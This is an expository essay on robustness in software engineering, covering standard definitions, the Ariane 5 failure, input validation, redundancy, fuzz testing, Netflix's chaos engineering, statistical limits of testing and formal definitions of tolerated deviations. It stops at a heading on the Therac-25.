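# Robustness to a changing operating environment, from hand-written to learned software

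## The classical definition of robustness in a changing environment

In software engineering, robustness is the degree to which a program keeps working when its environment differs from the one its designers expected. The difference can be small, such as a customer typing a letter where the program expects a number, or large, such as a new rocket flying a path that no earlier rocket flew. Engineers have had a standard definition since 1990 but have never fully agreed on what it covers. For programs that stay in use for years, the most important disagreement is whether a program still counts as robust if somebody has to alter it to keep it working.

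### Specification, environment and requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of the field that works out what a system is for, keeps three things apart. A requirement is what must be true in the world for the system to count as working. A specification is a statement of what the program itself must do, given its inputs. The operating environment is everything outside the program that affects whether it meets its requirements: users, inputs, hardware, networks, other software, the physical world. Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, gives the relation between them as

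S, E ⊨ R

The sign ⊨ means "entails". If the program satisfies its specification S and the designers' assumptions E about the environment are true, the requirement R must hold.

An invented example shows how much meeting the requirement depends on E. A small company uses a program to schedule payments to its suppliers, which are due thirty days after the date on each invoice. The requirement is that every supplier is paid on the due date. Under the specification, the program reads the first number in the date field as the day and the second as the month, then schedules payment for thirty days later. The unwritten assumption is that suppliers put the day first. This works for years. Then the company takes on a supplier in Ohio, whose invoice of 4 March 2026 carries the date 03/04/2026. The program reads this as 3 April and schedules payment for 3 May. The money was due on 3 April, so it arrives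 thirty days late.

The program still meets its specification, and the entailment still holds, because it guarantees R only where E is true. Once E is false, R may still hold by chance (an Ohio invoice dated 05/05/2026 gets paid on time), but nobody can rely on it.

Kang writes E′ for the environment that the program actually meets and calls the difference between E and E′ an environmental deviation. Examples include a network delay some milliseconds longer than expected and a hospital worker entering a prescription into an infusion pump with the steps out of order. If S and E′ no longer entail R, the engineer must find a revised program S′ such that S′, E′ ⊨ R. Kang adds that no practical system will withstand every deviation, since each safeguard costs money and makes the system more complicated. A system is therefore robust only to particular deviations.

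The formula does not include time, but whether a program is robust depends on when it becomes able to handle a change. If the designers think of American dates before release and make the program check each supplier's country, the program they ship is robust to the Ohio invoice. If a maintainer adds the same check in June, after a complaint, the company ends up with the same S′, but the program it had in March was not robust to that invoice.

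### The standard definitions

In 1990, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defined robustness in its glossary of software terms, standard 610.12, as the degree to which a system or component can "function correctly in the presence ...". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, found nearly the same wording in the international vocabulary standard of 2017.

The definition does not say whether "correctly" means in line with the specification or in line with the requirement, and the invoice program meets only the first. Ladkin points to the word "degree", which makes it almost meaningless to ask whether a system is robust rather than how robust it is. He also thinks that half of the definition does not apply to software, because heat or damp can stop a computer but cannot change a program's logic. That leaves correct behaviour on invalid inputs. The standard for software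 in civil aircraft, listed as DO-178C/ED-12C in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), has this narrower scope. In Ladkin's quotation, robustness is the extent to which software can "continue to operate correctly despite the introduction of ...".

The definition then depends on what counts as "invalid". Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database of body temperatures. If the programmer declares a valid range of 35 to 38 °C, an entry of 34 is invalid and the program can reject it, but the same entry is valid if the range is 33 to 40 °C. A nurse who measures 38 and types 36 has made a mistaken entry that is valid under either range, so no range check will find it. Ladkin writes that mature techniques can guarantee that invalid values cause no errors while a program runs. Software built correctly with these techniques is perfectly robust in the standard's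 sense.

That is a real achievement, but it would not have helped the supplier in Ohio. An invoice dated 03/25/2026 is invalid on a day-first reading because there is no twenty-fifth month, so a careful program would stop and prompt the user. The date 03/04/2026 is valid on the same reading, so the program would accept it as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March. Ladkin is right that the environment cannot change what a program computes, but it can change whether the result is useful, which the narrow definition does not cover.

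Loose use of the word "robust" has had consequences outside engineering. Ladkin wrote his article about *Bates v Post Office*, a 2019 English civil case over Horizon, the Post Office's system for processing branch transactions. Prosecutors had accused sub-postmasters of fraud, contending that Horizon had handled the transactions correctly, and courts had convicted some of them. The Post Office's barrister argued that Horizon was robust, by which he meant that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that controls reduced the remaining risk to a very low level. The judge found it possible that Horizon had completed some transactions wrongly and had shown others that never took place. Ladkin objects that the barrister was making a claim about failure rates and back-up measures, which had little to do with invalid inputs. Supporting that claim would require figures for how often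 the system and its back-ups fail, and evidence of whether a single cause can disable both.

A third definition comes from research on dependability, which roughly means service that users can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults". Three years earlier, Avizienis and other co-authors had written "erroneous input" instead of "external faults". The newer wording is much broader, because external faults can come from users, administrators, intruders, other systems, the infrastructure or the physical world. These faults do harm only through a weakness already in the program.

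Avizienis and colleagues also settle the question that the IEEE left open. They judge failure by what the system is for, regardless of the written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, and then the fault lies in the specification. The specification faults they list include omissions in the description of the environment. This fits the invoice program well, but the word "fault" is awkward for what happens outside the system, because the supplier in Ohio has done nothing wrong.

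In *Robustness*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2021) found no definition of robustness in the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, the International Organization for Standardization's catalogue of software qualities. They did find a definition of reliability, with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability as related concepts. The 2014 guide to the software engineering body of knowledge does not mention robustness either.

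### Reliability, fault tolerance and resilience

Robustness differs from reliability in that it concerns what happens when a program leaves E, while reliability concerns how the program performs inside it. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions", and software engineers usually express it as a probability. The conditions are fixed in advance. The invoice program could process a million day-first invoices without an error, but the resulting reliability figure would not measure how it handles month-first invoices.

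Fault tolerance is closer to robustness. Avizienis and colleagues use the term for the means of avoiding service failures when faults are present, and those faults may be internal, such as a worn-out disk or a bug in one module. If a second computer takes over when the first one fails, the payment system has tolerated a fault, but its environment may not have changed. The two properties overlap when an external event, such as a power surge, disables an internal part.

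Resilience has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Avizienis and colleagues list it as a synonym of fault tolerance, alongside "self-repair" and "self-healing". The ISO catalogue has a separate term, recoverability, for restoring a system's data and desired state after an interruption. A payment program that crashes on every American invoice and restarts cleanly each time is recoverable, but it is not robust to those invoices.

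### Where "without modification" comes from

None of these definitions contains the words "without modification", but they seem to imply this condition, since the thing that functions correctly is the program as it stands. Systems engineers had reason to state it explicitly because they deal with whole products over their whole lives. Fricke and Schulz (2005), in *Design for changeability (DfC)*, argued that designers must plan for markets, technology and neighbouring systems to change while a product is in service. They named four aspects of changeability: flexibility, agility, robustness and adaptability. They included robustness, the property of not needing to change, because all four are ways of dealing with change. In systems engineering terms, people can alter a flexible system easily and an agile one quickly, while a robust or adaptable system usually copes without human intervention.

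*Defining System Changeability* (Ross, Rhodes and Hastings, 2007) describes two classical ways to keep a system valuable to the people who depend on it. One is to build an alterable system and change it to meet new needs. The other is to build a robust system that continues to meet needs despite changes. The paper calls a system flexible if the agent of change is outside the system's boundary and adaptable if the agent is inside it.

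In the accounts office, a robust invoice program handles both date formats from its first day. An adaptable one starts by reading dates with the day first, detects that a supplier's invoices keep showing months numbered 17 and 25, and switches format for that supplier by itself. A flexible one has a settings page where a clerk can make the switch in a minute. All three could get the Ohio supplier paid on time, but only the robust program reads the first invoice correctly.

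The terms overlap, because Ross, Rhodes and Hastings called the goal that both approaches serve "value robustness". A system can therefore be value-robust because somebody keeps altering it. In the journal version of their paper, *Defining changeability* (2008), they blamed ambiguous definitions for engineers' inability to specify, design and verify such properties.

Whether a system is robust also depends on where one draws its boundary. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by the involvement of an external agent, such as a repairman, but they add that repair can count as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the repairman. Similarly, an invoice program that fails on American dates becomes robust if "the system" includes the woman who maintains it. Drawing the boundary this way is legitimate as long as whoever claims robustness says what the system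 includes, since the claim is otherwise hard to check.

### The dispute over strict specification

Kazman and colleagues later gathered the earlier definitions into four conditions. A robust system behaves acceptably in normal conditions over its lifetime; it behaves acceptably under stress, such as a spike in load; it can recover from, or adapt to, states outside its operating specification; and it can evolve "with only minor changes" as its environment changes. The fourth condition allows small modifications, so this definition is not limited to systems that stay unaltered.

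They were uneasy about this wide sense of robustness. They point out that a system that accepts new kinds of sensor with little work is extensible, and one that survives a platform upgrade with little effort is maintainable, so robustness in this sense could overlap with every other software quality. They sensibly leave it out of the focus of their report. "Minor" also needs a measure before anyone can test for it, and work on adaptability has at least proposed one. According to *System Adaptability*, an article in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, Gu, Hashemian and Nee defined adaptability in 2004 as a normalised saving in switching from one product to another.

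*Building Robust Systems* (Sussman, 2007) argues for the wide sense of robustness. In Sussman's view, a robust system behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated, and the most robust systems are evolvable, meaning that people can adapt them to new situations with little modification. He took biological systems as his model. In a passage that Kazman and colleagues quote, he criticized how his own field trains engineers. They learn to put correctness first and to achieve it by writing formal specifications for the parts, then proving that the combined parts meet the specification of the whole. Sussman asserted that this discipline "enhances the brittleness of systems" and that engineers must discard it to build truly robust systems.

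The argument is persuasive because specifications do leave things out. *Conscientious Software* describes a spacecraft whose designers divide it neatly into subsystems. A disk drive belongs to one subsystem, but when it spins up it also draws power, gives off heat and acts as a gyroscope, and a static specification can hardly list every such interaction. The same essay cites Tandem Computers, which set out to build reliable machines and traced many failures to faults in the specifications. Steven Gribble reached a similar view through his work on operating systems. In Huang's summary of his workshop paper, most designers try to make systems robust by predicting the operating conditions and building for those, but a system that relies on prediction alone tends to be fragile, because tight coupling lets a small disturbance bring down the whole system.

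Without a specification, nobody can tell whether unexpected behaviour is a failure. Ladkin's guarantee against run-time errors, which is about the strongest promise anyone can make for a program, depends on exact statements of which values are allowed. Robustness in Sussman's sense is also hard to test in advance, because anyone who writes a test for a situation has already anticipated it. Looseness can also hide errors. A forgiving invoice program that guesses at date formats will correctly read 03/25/2026 as 25 March, but it must also guess at 03/04/2026, and it gives no warning that it is guessing. A strict program would have stopped at the first date and alerted a clerk to the new format.

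Sussman seems right about the problem, but his remedy is less convincing. The failure in the accounts office came from unwritten assumptions about the environment (E), and discarding the specification (S) would not have alerted anyone to Ohio.

Meir Lehman and David Parnas approached the problem through software maintenance. Lehman, who studied how large programs grow from release to release, held that a program in real use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Parnas agreed in a 1994 essay on the ageing of software, and added that programs also decay because people alter them without understanding their design. (Avizienis and colleagues use "software aging" to mean the build-up of errors, such as leaked memory, while a program runs.) If Lehman is right, robustness without modification can only be temporary, and if Parnas is also right, each modification shortens the program's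 useful life. That is a good reason to want a program that needs few modifications.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, because much depends on how fast the environment changes compared with how fast people can respond. An accounts office can tolerate one late payment and a repair the next day, but other systems can't wait that long.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European space launcher, veered off its path about forty seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions (1996) reported the findings of the inquiry board he chaired.

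The launcher carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other on standby. Each measured the rocket's attitude and movement and could send the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The design, especially the software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it worked well.

One part of the software aligned the unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane models, the engineers still let it run for fifty seconds after the unit entered flight mode, about forty of them after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the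 two launchers would have common software.

The alignment function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and at 36.7 seconds the number exceeded that limit. The standby unit registered an error and shut down, and about a twentieth of a second later the active unit did the same and sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees against the airflow, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

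E lacked a statement that the horizontal bias stays small for the first forty seconds of flight, which was true of Ariane 4. The engineers had worked out that seven variables could overflow in this way and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a wide margin of safety, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked that judgement against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The specification did require the processor to stop on any exception, and the supplier, as Lions put it, "was only following the specification given to it".

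The classical definitions fit this case unevenly. The unit did well under "stressful environmental conditions", since equipment tests had covered all the environmental factors and gone beyond what the engineers expected for Ariane 5. The velocity it sensed was real, so the input was invalid only because it exceeded a limit that the specification did not mention. The unit's record on Ariane 4 was evidence of reliability only under Ariane 4's conditions. A duplicate unit provided fault tolerance, but the designers had random hardware failures in mind, and an error in shared software makes both units fail. Ladkin warns of this weakness in back-up measures, that a single cause can disable both the main system and its back-up. Avizienis and colleagues' fault of omission, a gap in the description of the environment, describes the case best.

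Both sides of the dispute over specification can cite the accident as evidence. Advocates of strictness can argue that the specification was not strict enough because it omitted the trajectory. Including it would have given the supplier reason to test against it, and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. Full simulations with the real unit in the loop would also have exposed it, but the project dropped its plans for them in 1992. Sussman's sympathisers can argue that the overflow destroyed the rocket only because it triggered an order to halt. Since the alignment function served no purpose after lift-off, a unit that ignored the error and kept sending its best estimates would apparently have lost nothing.

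The board recommended both putting trajectory data into specifications and tests and never letting a sensor stop sending its best-effort data. It also rejected the view, which it had found in the project, that software is correct until shown to be at fault. The evidence supports both recommendations, since the unwritten assumption led to the error and the rigid response to the error led to the loss of the launcher. There was no time to modify the software, because the rocket broke up a little over two seconds after the first unit failed.

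The board also recommended going through all the flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the quantities it receives, which in the notation above means writing down E. Researchers were slow to take this up. In *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness*, Shahrokni and Feldt (2012) selected 144 relevant papers from more than 9,000 search results from 1990 onwards. Most either dealt with testing operating systems and bought-in components or proposed designs, usually with little evaluation beyond small example systems. Shahrokni and Feldt found few results on how to determine and specify what a system should withstand. Nine years later, Kang wrote that software engineering appeared to lack general, systematic methods for this outside special fields such as distributed systems, where engineers design for machine and network failures from the start.

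## How hand-written software is made robust and tested

Kang's complaint was about deciding what a program should withstand. Engineers have done better at the next step, building in protection and then attacking the program to see whether the protection holds. Kazman and colleagues list more than two dozen protective techniques. They start from a requirement common to nearly all of them, that a fault must be detected or anticipated before a system can respond to it.

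### Input checks and Postel's principle

The simplest protection is input validation, in which the program checks each incoming value against the expected type, length and range, and rejects any value that doesn't fit. If the vulnerable part is a bought-in component that engineers can't alter, they put a wrapper around it, a thin layer of code that filters its inputs and outputs. HEALERS, one of the tools that Shahrokni and Feldt reviewed, reads the header files and manual pages of a C library and generates a wrapper for each function, which checks the arguments before the function runs. These checks can't catch a bad value that looks valid, such as the Ohio supplier's 03/04/2026.

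Refusing input can stop programs by different authors from working together, because the authors may have read the same protocol document differently. In an early specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel acknowledged that interpretations could differ and advised that an implementation be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Engineers call this Postel's principle, or the robustness principle. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, its purpose was to let as many separately written network programs as possible work together, not to excuse carelessness. *A Patch for Postel’s Robustness Principle* quotes a later Internet standard that repeats the advice and, in the same passage, tells programmers to assume a network full of "malevolent entities" sending the most harmful packets they can devise.

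The most thorough criticism comes from Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document for the Internet Architecture Board. They accept that network software must survive defects and attacks, but they no longer recommend tolerating input that the specification did not foresee as a general rule. Suppose a popular program sends slightly malformed messages. If every receiver tolerates them, the program's makers never learn of the mistake. Anyone who writes a new receiver must then tolerate the messages too or fail to connect, so after some years the mistake is effectively part of the protocol.

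Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection whenever a client's opening message ended in an empty extension field, so the makers of client programs had to ensure that something non-empty came last. (The receivers were too strict in this case and the senders gave way, so it illustrates how errors become entrenched better than it illustrates liberal receiving.)

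Thomson and Schinazi propose maintenance, in which people report the discrepancy, amend the specification and update the programs. They concede that this only works where people can update deployed software, and that such updates are sometimes rare or impossible. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people should keep modifying programs after deployment. Postel's rule helps a program that nobody will update again to work with other programs its author never encountered, while Thomson and Schinazi would rather people kept updating it.

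A middle course, which seems the best of the three where it is available, is to define in the specification how errors are tolerated, so that every implementation handles the same bad message in the same way. The specification for BGP, the protocol by which networks exchange routes, required a router to reset its whole session after one malformed update. Many routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted this practice with precise rules for each kind of error.

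### Redundancy, voting and recovery blocks

Redundancy detects faults by comparing results. In triple modular redundancy, which hardware engineers were using by 1951, three components receive the same input and pass their outputs to a voter. If one output differs, the voter reports a fault and uses the majority's answer. Suppose each component is wrong once in 100 inputs and the errors are independent. At least two are wrong together with probability

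3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 times in 10,000, which is some thirty times better than one component alone.

The improvement requires the components to fail independently. Three copies of one program make the same mistake on the same input, as Ariane 5's two reference units did, so voting doesn't catch the mistake and the error rate stays at 1 in 100. Kazman and colleagues describe two ways to make the components differ.

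In N-version programming, developers write several different programs to do the same job. This makes a shared error less likely but costs far more, and an error in a common specification still affects every version. Analytic redundancy varies the inputs and requirements as well. For example, an aircraft can calculate its altitude from air pressure, from a radar altimeter, or from the distance and angle to a point on the ground. These figures rarely agree exactly, so the voter can't just choose the most common result. It may have to account for which sensors are reliable at that moment and blend their readings, so greater diversity makes faults harder to detect.

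In a recovery block, a primary routine computes a result and an acceptance test checks it. If the result fails, the program passes the same input to a second routine, and so on down the list. This method needs no spare hardware. A variant that runs all the routines at once is faster but uses more processing.

A second routine helps only if the acceptance test catches the first one's error. For the invoice program, a sensible test rejects any date later than the day the invoice arrives. When the Ohio invoice of 4 March comes in, the day-first routine reads the date as 3 April, the test fails, and a month-first routine then reads it correctly. But the day-first routine reads an invoice of 3 April, written 04/03/2026, as 4 March. That date is in the past, so it passes the test, the month-first routine that would have read it correctly never runs, and the company pays a month early.

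### Timeouts, circuit breakers and health monitors

A common problem in a service spread over many computers is that one program answers another late or not at all. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix handles this. Each call to another service has a timeout. If it expires, the caller can retry on a different server, which helps when the trouble is brief or confined to one machine. If every server is returning errors, the caller falls back on a sensible default, such as showing currently popular films instead of a personal selection.

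Repeatedly waiting for a failing service can slow down the rest of the system. A circuit breaker prevents this by wrapping the service and monitoring its behaviour. Once the service appears to be failing, the wrapper stops passing requests on and immediately returns an error to every caller. Health monitors check for failures between requests. A monitor may send each component a short message and wait for the echo, or the component may send a regular "heartbeat" without being prompted. Someone has to choose how long the monitor waits, because a short limit marks healthy components as failed and a long one delays recovery.

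These devices detect failure through silence, slowness and error messages, so they miss a service that promptly returns wrong answers. They can also miss a real error. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure in which a service returned a momentary error and a cache in front of it stored the error as though it were an answer. Other clients that made the same request then got the stored error.

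Gabriel and Goldman, as reported by Shahrokni and Feldt, argued that explicit error detection and handling make a program more complicated and harder to maintain. Such code also runs rarely, so its mistakes stay hidden until it is needed. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92 per cent of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors, which is a strong reason to test error handling by causing errors on purpose.

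### Fuzzing and the crash-or-hang criterion

One stormy night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a dial-up line. The rain put stray characters on the line, and he noticed them crashing basic Unix programs. The incident led Miller, Fredriksen and So to test the problem systematically in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, though later work usually gives the 1990 date of its journal publication). They wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, and fed streams of up to 100,000 of them to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. Some streams contained only printable characters, and others included control characters and zero bytes.

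The main tests covered six versions of Unix. The share of utilities that crashed or hung on at least one input stream ranged from 24.5 per cent on IBM's AIX (12 of 49) to 33.3 per cent on a Hewlett-Packard system (25 of 75). Some of these versions had been through commercial product testing.

Any test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For most of these inputs, nobody could say what the right output was, because no manual explains what an equation formatter should do with 100,000 random characters. Miller and colleagues therefore checked only whether the program crashed or appeared to loop for ever. Almost no program's specification allows either, so the same criterion worked for all 88. It was also easy to apply, because Unix leaves a file behind when a program crashes, and a script could check for that file.

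Under this criterion, a crash is almost certainly a fault, but a pass is only weak evidence that the program is correct. A utility that printed nonsense and then stopped normally counted as a success, so the invoice program would pass on every American date.

The same simple criterion let researchers repeat the experiment for thirty years. In 1995, *Fuzz Revisited* reported failures in over 40 per cent of the basic programs on the worst of nine Unix versions, although every system that appeared in both studies had improved. Miller and Cooksey recalled a test in 2000 in which random but valid mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45 per cent of the programs tried on two versions of Windows. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) summarises a repeat from 2020, in which 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. The sets of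 programs differ too much to show a clear trend, but it is striking that such a crude method still found failures when tools for it had been free for years.

### Ballista and fault injection

Ballista, which Shahrokni and Feldt call the best-known work in robustness testing, chooses its bad inputs more carefully. It mainly tested operating systems that follow POSIX, a standard for the functions that Unix-like systems offer to other programs. Ballista calls each function with random and extreme values that match the type of each parameter. A function that reads from a file might receive a file pointer that points nowhere, a missing buffer, or the largest integer the machine can hold. Values like these caused the most frequent failures, and the tests found significant numbers of failures in many well-known operating systems.

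The researchers graded failures on a five-level scale whose initials spell CRASH:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system crashes, or several tasks suffer |
| Restart | A task hangs and needs restarting |
| Abort | A task ends abnormally |
| Silent | The function returns no error code when it should |
| Hindering | The function returns the wrong error code |

An automatic test can detect a catastrophic, restart or abort failure without any information about what the function is for. To find a silent or hindering failure, the tester must know which error the function should have reported, so the oracle needs part of the specification. The order of severity suits an operating system, where a crash can stop everybody's work, but it would be wrong for the accounts office, where a program that aborted on American dates would do less harm than one that silently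 misread them.

Fault injection tests a program by breaking the things it depends on. Hardware engineers have forced signals onto the pins of chips and bombarded them with heavy ions, while software researchers nearly always use other software to inject faults. In one series of studies, Ghosh and colleagues placed a layer between a program and the operating system that returned error codes in place of real results. If the program crashed, they classed it as non-robust. Voas and colleagues built a tool that takes a program, a description of its expected use and a list of unacceptable outcomes, and returns the places in the code where a fault could lead to one of those outcomes. Listing the unacceptable outcomes takes more work than looking for crashes, but the results are more informative.

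### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Jim Gray, an authority on reliable computing, noted that one route to high availability was to "install proven hardware and software, and then leave it alone". Netflix can't follow this advice, because its engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day. Each service's operating environment includes all the others, which other engineers keep changing.

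Netflix deliberately injects faults into its live system. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, and Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix engineers came to design for such losses routinely. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, the engineers simulate the failure of an entire Amazon region and redirect its traffic elsewhere. Basiri and colleagues call the general practice chaos engineering, which they define as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production.

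By 2019 Netflix had a platform that ran such experiments as controlled trials. Basiri and colleagues give the example of the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch. To test this at an engineer's request, the platform makes two small copies of the group of servers that calls bookmarks (two servers each, if the group has 180) and sends a random 1 per cent of users to each copy. Every call to bookmarks returns an error for one set of users, while the other set serves as the control. The platform then compares how many videos per second start successfully for each set, along with measures such as processor load.

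It also limits the damage by running experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, stopping them automatically if too many customers are harmed, and letting them together affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region.

The number of streams Netflix viewers start per second is a better oracle than whether the software crashes or hangs. It comes close to measuring the requirement R in Kang's formula, without needing a full specification of each service. It works because Netflix has millions of viewers and the rate changes slowly and predictably over a day. The accounts office has no comparable measure, since a supplier might complain weeks after a late payment, and there may be only one such supplier.

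The method also covers only the faults that someone thinks to inject. Basiri and colleagues write that confidence in past experiments declines as the system changes, so they want the experiments to run automatically and continually.

### The state of the evidence

Of the 144 papers in Shahrokni and Feldt's review, 68 dealt mainly with verification and validation, 51 with design, and only 3 with requirements. About 21 per cent had a strong evaluation, on large commercial systems or in industry, and most of those concerned testing. So the evidence for techniques that find weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence for techniques that prevent them, at least in research that uses the term robustness.

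The reviewers searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "robust" or "robustness", and they acknowledge that this left out work on security and defensive programming. The search would probably have missed the original fuzzing paper, whose title and summary refer to reliability rather than robustness.

Almost all the papers they did find concerned invalid inputs. Few covered timeouts, interrupts, unexpected events or stressful conditions, which the IEEE definition also includes. Chaos engineering has since addressed these other conditions. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found that most sources discuss defining a system's normal state, forming a hypothesis about it and varying real-world events. Fewer discuss running the experiments in production, although this is one of the method's founding principles. Netflix's practice of running them in production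 is therefore not representative of what other companies do.

### How much failure-free testing can prove

A fuzzing result of 25 per cent is a share of programs, each of which failed on at least one strange input. It gives no idea how often any of them fails in ordinary use. For that, engineers turned to probability well before anyone worried about learned software. John Musa, a pioneer of software reliability engineering, developed the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. If users present inputs of kind i with probability P(i), and the program fails on a fraction f(i) of them, its failure rate is

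p = Σ P(i) f(i)

A tester who draws inputs at random from the profile can estimate p directly. The most interesting case is the one in which nothing fails. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

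For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean runs the limit is about 1 per cent, because a program that fails on average once in 100 runs would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time.

The bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure, so 300 runs checked only for crashes and hangs give no bound on how often the program returns wrong answers. It also assumes that the runs are independent. A program that slowly leaks memory violates this assumption, because each run starts with less free memory than the one before. If a programmer changes the code, the earlier tests no longer count as evidence about the program in use, unless someone can show that the change does not affect their results.

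A common target for the most critical functions of an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low. Redundancy does not easily solve this problem, because the calculation for three voting components assumes that their errors are independent, and demonstrating independence at such low rates would itself take more testing than is feasible.

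This result limits what anyone can learn about a program from its test record. The program may still be excellent, and a proof or a very simple design can give good reasons to think so.

Even a modest bound on the failure rate holds only while the operational profile stays the same. Suppose the accounts office tests its program on 300 invoices drawn from its usual suppliers, all of whom put the day first, and finds no errors. The failure rate is then probably below 1 per cent. Then a tenth of the invoices start to come from Ohio, where the month comes first. The program silently misreads 132 of the 365 dates in a year, those on which the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. If invoices are spread evenly over the year, it now gets about 3.6 per cent of them wrong, although the code hasn't changed. The 300 tests included no American invoices, so they don't rule out that the program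 fails on every one, and the upper limit they support on the failure rate rises to about 11 per cent.

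## Robustness as the set of environments a program tolerates

The accounts office could tell from the 300 clean invoices how often its program failed with its usual suppliers, but not which other suppliers the program could handle. Several research groups have used descriptions of a program and its surroundings to try to calculate which environments the program can tolerate, without waiting for a record of failures.

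### Continuity of programs

Around 2010, Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman borrowed an idea from calculus: a small change in a program's input should cause only a small change in its output. In the stricter version, known as Lipschitz continuity, there is a constant K such that for any two inputs x and x′

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K |x − x′|

so the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. A program that converts dollars to pounds satisfies this, with K equal to the exchange rate.

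Branching code often doesn't preserve continuity. Suppose the payment program holds every invoice of £10,000 or more until a manager signs it. It pays an invoice for £9,999.99 on the due date, while one for £10,000 may wait for days, so a one-penny change in the input can cause a large jump in the output. A branch preserves continuity only if both sides give the same result at the dividing line, as when a late fee starts at zero on the due date and grows from there. But the office wants the jump at £10,000, so a lack of continuity isn't always a defect.

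Many inputs also have no natural measure of distance. Nobody can say how far the X key is from the E key in any sense that matters to a program. For this reason Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, considered the control engineer's version of continuity a poor fit for the discrete behaviour of software. They describe several attempts to adapt it. Bloem and colleagues compared the number of wrong outputs with the number of wrong inputs, and Tabuada and colleagues gave each deviation a cost and required cheap deviations to have cheap consequences. Somebody still has to choose the costs. (Continuity suits numerical inputs better, and a similar idea reappears in work on image classifiers.)

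### The largest set of tolerated deviations

Zhang, Garlan and Kang define a program's robustness as the set of all unexpected things the environment can do without making the program break a given rule. This definition does not use distances.

They describe the program and its environment as state machines, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows labeled with actions. A trace is a sequence of actions that follows the arrows from the starting state. In the combination M‖E, the machine M and the environment E take shared actions together and other actions separately. The rule P is a safety property, meaning that some bad event must never happen. Kang's formula S, E ⊨ R then becomes M‖E ⊨ P.

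Let δ be a set of traces that M permits but that E never produces, and let E′ be an environment that can produce every trace that E does and every trace in δ. M is robust against δ if M‖E′ ⊨ P. The robustness of M, written Δ(M, E, P), is the largest δ for which this holds. There is only one largest set because each trace is safe or unsafe by itself, so combining safe traces does not make any of them unsafe.

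To compute Δ, the researchers first find W, the largest set of environmental behaviours under which M keeps to P. They combine M with a version of P that has an explicit error state, then hide every action that the environment doesn't share. If M could reach the error from some state through hidden actions alone, no environment could prevent it, so they count that state as an error too. They then merge the states that the environment can't tell apart and delete the error state, which leaves W. Subtracting the normal behaviour gives

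Δ(M, E, P) = beh(W) − beh(E)

where beh stands for the set of traces, restricted to the shared actions. This set can be infinite, since an operator might press the same key any number of times. The tool therefore groups together all traces that depart from normal behaviour at the same state and by the same action, and shows the engineer the shortest trace in each group.

### The Therac-25 sequence

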